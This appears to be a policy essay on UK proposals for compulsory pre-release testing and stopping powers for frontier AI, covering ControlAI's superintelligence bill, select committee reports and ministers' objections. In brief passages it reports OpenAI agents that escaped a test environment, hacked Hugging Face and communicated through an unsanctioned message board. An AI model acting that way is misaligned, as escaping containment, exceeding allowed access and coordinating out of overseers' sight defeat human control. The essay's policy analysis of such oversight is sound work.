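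Lord Markham, who would warn again in June against Britain restricting itself, said that superintelligence would need far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon, so North Korea or al-Qaeda could more easily build it in secret. Goldsmith had given a reason to doubt this in Fairfax's debate: the most advanced systems depend on massive data centres and on chips that only a few machines can make, so governments have places to monitor. Monitoring would become harder if training became much cheaper.

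Tarassenko also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted the government to consult on whether to give AISI a statutory footing, and whether the law should make companies "open up their models for safety testing". According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that AISI's close collaboration with the companies was "the best way to proceed". She would not speculate about legislation.

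Berger made the most direct request for testing by a signatory on 3 February, when she told Leong that AI "should have independent pre- and post-deployment testing". She compared AI to medical research and weapons manufacturing, which Britain already regulates, and said leading AI companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges. Leong said the government would legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation. Viscount Colville, also a signatory, asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law that he said made developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong answered by talking about skills training and support for small businesses (Parallel Parliament).

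Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who was not on ControlAI's list of signatories, led a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. PauseAI UK, another campaign group, helped to organise the debate and ran its own letter, which more than 60 politicians signed (PauseAI UK, 2026). *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP on ControlAI's list, would open another debate. Lake's debate was the first only if Mohamed's is not counted.

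### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI's own proposals go well beyond its statement. One of its early policy briefs, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed making AISI an independent regulator that licensed frontier developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10^25 computing operations would have had to get a licence and submit plans for managing the risks. A board could have ordered a model's shutdown. The state could have stopped dangerous models, even before training began, but the brief did not set out a testing regime.

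Sobel, a signatory, made a similar proposal in December 2025 in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). He argued that leading companies were openly trying to build smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it. He wanted to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the likely regulator, and to leave specialised AI free to develop.

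ControlAI then drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one, intentionally or recklessly, would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

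The draft bill would also affect much nearer-term work. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain "precursor" skills, including the ability to hack computer systems or design weapons independently. Using AI to do AI research with little human direction would be a crime. Fairfax told peers that companies were already developing machines that could improve themselves. If he was right, the bill would prohibit some of what frontier developers do now.

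The draft's testing power is strong but narrow. The home secretary could send inspectors to a developer, who would have to let them use and test any AI system. The inspectors could forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would presumably stop it from training a model to pass. Anyone who refused would risk two years in prison. But the inspectors would check compliance with the ban and its precautions, and the draft does not require every frontier model to be tested before release. It does not name AISI, though ministers could delegate enforcement to a public authority. A company would not commit an offence if it did all its development abroad, and most of the leading developers could do so.

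Sobel introduced a bill of the same name on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew it up. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". In July he had cited OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who thought the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet (PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*).

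Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 of them were former ministers. The letter was a firmer commitment than the statement because it named a particular bill. It had fewer signatories than the statement, which had 93 supporters at Westminster, but at least one of the letter's signatories, Baroness Benjamin, had not been on the statement's list in May.

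According to Figueiredo, the government said the ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

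John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, which a developer can avoid by using licensed or original data. Copyright law also contains no test of whether a model is dangerous. Narayan's argument applies only to models built in Britain. American companies can train models at home and sell them to British customers, and AISI would still need the companies' consent to test the models before they are sold.

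## Statutory powers to test and stop models, and the case against them

Three select committees challenged this reliance on consent in the autumn of 2026, and two of them asked for new law and a new regulator. The government was undecided for most of the autumn, but in December the business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing.

### The September letters

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan on 4 September. Her letter began with the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July after communicating through an unsanctioned message board (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents, how confident ministers were in developers' own pre-release evaluations, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering "additional statutory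 requirements".

She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He was taking a global lobbying job with Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

She wanted answers by 18 September. On 23 September Narayan set out his position in a letter to a different chair, Liam Byrne of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who had written to him separately. Narayan (2026) enclosed an article he had written for the Times and said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That wording leaves room for a testing law without promising one, and it doesn't show whether he thought the voluntary commitments were still enough.

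### The human rights committee's AI Bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Alex Sobel, who by then chaired the committee, had introduced his superintelligence bill six days earlier. But the report is mostly about harms AI is already causing, such as sexualised deepfakes, software that profiles prisoners, and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

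The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and are badly placed to spot risks that come from the design. The committee therefore wanted an AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses, risk-based rules for the rest, and strong sanctions. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the regulator would cover the whole AI supply chain. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the 20 recommendations include due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that deploy AI.

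In its chapter on the problems with existing protections, the Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed evaluation by regulators before a product reaches the market. Its chapter on remedies takes up prior approval for high-risk activities. This approval would apply to an activity, such as police scanning faces in a shopping street, and not to a model. A frontier model has no single use, so its developer could release it and leave the approvals to whoever later used it for something risky. The due diligence duty is closer to a testing duty because it falls on the developer. But the committee was mainly concerned with equality, privacy and redress, and a developer could check all of those without testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

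In February, Narayan defended the existing arrangement to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as "an appropriate starting position". The committee asks for much more in its report.

### *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee went furthest on frontier models. Seven of its eleven members are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat. Before its hearing on 13 October, it published letters to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and listed the questions it might ask them. One was whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether testing before release should be "legally mandatory" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

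Former OpenAI researchers spoke first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he no longer believed the company would act responsibly, told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that OpenAI had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) also reports Adler's caveat that he left in late 2024 and the culture may have changed since.

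Two people who left a company unhappy cannot show how the whole industry behaves, but their evidence is relevant to what kind of law would work. If staff feel pressure to play down danger, they will write their company's safety reports under that pressure, so someone outside the company would have to check any reports the law requires.

The companies sent policy executives. Anthropic's was Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared last, with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. Byrne, who advocates legislation, said afterwards in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the hearing had revealed "disarray among the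 tech giants" over what the rules should be. He also said there that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act, which is consistent with Narayan's letter of three weeks before.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report followed on 18 November. The committee praised AISI's work as invaluable but warned that a developer that cooperates by choice can still withhold a new model, keep quiet about an incident, or carry on when AISI judges the model less safe than the company does. It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of powers over model access, pre-release evidence and stopping a release. Another is that nobody outside a company has to check its safety claims.

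Byrne gave an example of the verification problem on 30 November, while questioning Andy Burnham at the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs examine the prime minister. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The redactions may have been justified, for example by security concerns. Readers of the redacted version cannot judge that, but an official verifier with a legal right to the full text could.

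Some of the other gaps show why a test just before release would not be enough. One is the lack of controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Another is the lack of safeguards for irreversible release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download and run a copy, so an order to withdraw the model achieves very little. A third is that the law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. A power to stop models depends on that definition, because without it a developer cannot know what standard its model must meet, and a regulator would have trouble defending its decision in court.

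The committee did not think testing rules would be enough on their own. It suggested combining targeted legislation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also made an economic case for regulation. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

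### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wrote that AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talented staff. It wanted to protect both, which is the argument for giving the new powers to a separate regulator. A developer's engineers may show an unfinished model and its embarrassing failures to scientists who can help fix it, but they would probably be more careful with an inspector who could fine the company or cancel its launch.

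The separation has a weakness, though. If AISI's findings go to the regulator, a company has almost as much reason to be guarded with AISI as before. If they do not, the regulator has to build its own team of testers and compete with AISI for the same few experts. Officials fear that any new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, the Guardian reported. The access is valuable. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

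But voluntary testing is also insecure. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that the operating model behind them "has been under threat" because it relies on the companies' goodwill. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the regulator a right of access that applies only when a developer has refused AISI. Companies that cooperated would notice little change.

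### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While the committees asked for a new AI law, the government already had a bill in Parliament that it could use, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The bill, carried over from the previous session, is meant to protect essential computer systems. Its clearest link to AI is that it brings data centres within the rules. In May 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would amend it because of the weaknesses that Claude Mythos had exposed. The government replied that it would keep the matter under review (Westminster Brief).

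Sobel's emergency shutdown amendment that March would have created a power to stop models but would not have required anyone to test them first. As Smith describes it, the government's October clause is closer to a testing power, because ministers could require developers to test their models. Whatever the clause's exact reach, Byrne's committee still wrote on 18 November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and no statutory power of access.

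Even as Smith describes it, the clause would fall short of a general testing duty. A duty would apply to every frontier model automatically, but a power to require tests has no effect until a minister decides to use it and confront the developer. Smith also describes nothing that would delay a release while the tests took place. And because the clause is in a cyber security bill, ministers might find it easier to justify testing a model's hacking ability than testing whether it helps people make a pathogen.

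### The ministers' case

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that no single country could pass a law of the kind campaigners wanted. He said that making independent pre-release tests a legal duty would be counter-productive, and he worried about a situation where Britain legislated "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". This is hard to reconcile with a government clause that would let ministers require tests, unless he objects to a permanent duty but accepts a power for ministers to use if needed.

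His argument starts from the fact that the leading developers are foreign. Byrne's committee agreed that American and Chinese firms make most of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. But Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. Ministers accept this in other areas. Narayan told the human rights committee in February that AI developers are subject to British data protection and equality law, and that the government was making them criminally liable over models' ability to create child sexual abuse material. Byrne's answer is weaker for Chinese open-weight models, which a British user can download without buying anything from the developer.

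Reynolds's prediction that developers would withhold their models is harder to assess. They might do so, and the harm could be serious, because British companies would lose tools that their competitors had and British defenders might face AI-assisted attacks without the best AI to help them. In a similar case, Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain and America in March 2023 but delayed it in the EU until July, while the Irish privacy regulator asked questions about it. The EU has since required developers of the largest models to evaluate them, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell there. Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it, which makes the European example only partly reassuring.

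Reynolds's warning is more plausible as an objection to a power to stop releases than to a right of access to models. By Narayan's account, three of the leading developers already give AISI their recent core models before release. A law requiring them to continue would add little to their burden, and it would be odd for them to abandon British customers over it. A power to stop a release is a much bigger threat, because a company that launches a few weeks late can lose customers to a rival.

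Ministers would rather get an international agreement first. On 30 November Burnham gave the Liaison Committee four principles for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and the use of AI for good. He said independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Byrne, whose list of gaps includes verification and incident reporting, welcomed the principles as echoing his report. But Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and did not announce a British law to put them into effect.

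Burnham also gave evidence against Reynolds's prediction. He said he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought "intervention is needed". Companies that want governments to intervene seem less likely to leave a country that does. But they may want rules that bind all their competitors at once, and a British law would not cover a rival's sales in other countries.

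An agreement could take a long time. Reynolds himself described the race as largely a competition between the United States and China, which is a reason to expect slow progress in a forum where both have a seat. Burnham had just read MPs a letter in which AISI said that AI capabilities could, on the current course, "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI stressed that this was highly uncertain. Still, if this is a serious possibility, ministers should weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of losing access. Byrne's committee also supports a global convention, and has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, but it wants domestic legislation alongside it. Britain could pass a law on access now and amend it to match a later agreement.

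### A refusal two weeks before release

Suppose an American company plans to release a new model worldwide, including in Britain, in a fortnight. AISI asks to test it, but the company refuses because it is short of time and believes its own tests are adequate.

The company has broken no law. AISI can ask again, and it can warn ministers, who can telephone the chief executive or criticise the company in public. The company releases the model on schedule. AISI can then test it as any customer could, but the public will already have it. If Parliament had passed the October clause as Smith describes it, ministers could order the company to test the model, though they would have to act quickly and might get the results after the launch.

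The Holmes Bill would change very little if a company refused to let AISI test a model before release. The Bill's AI Authority would coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor systemic risks, and it might well record the refusal as a gap. If ministers had made the necessary regulations, the company would have to admit an accredited auditor at some point, but the auditor would not come from AISI and the audit might not happen before the release.

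Under Lord Tarassenko's proposal, AISI would be an independent statutory body, so a minister could not close it down to placate the company in the dispute. It is unclear whether AISI could insist on seeing the model, because he has asked the government to consult on compulsory access but did not include it when he described his bill in June. AISI could advise ministers that nobody had independently tested the model. The ban he envisaged was for AI designed by other AI, so it might not apply to this model, and ministers would decide whether to impose it.

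The Byrne committee's plan is the only one of the four aimed at each step of the problem. A statutory power of access would make it unlawful for a company to refuse testers access. The company would have to present evidence for its safety case before launch, and an independent body would check it. If the evidence was missing or alarming, the regulator could halt deployment. How this would work in a fortnight depends on details an Act would have to settle, such as how much notice a developer must give, how long testers may take, and whether a model stays off the market until they finish.

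A British order would stop sales only in Britain. The company could still launch the model in America, and a criminal there could use it to attack a British hospital. British customers would meanwhile go without it, which is the loss of access that Reynolds fears. If AISI would have passed the model, they would lose out for no safety benefit beyond the check itself. The company could end the delay by letting AISI test the model.
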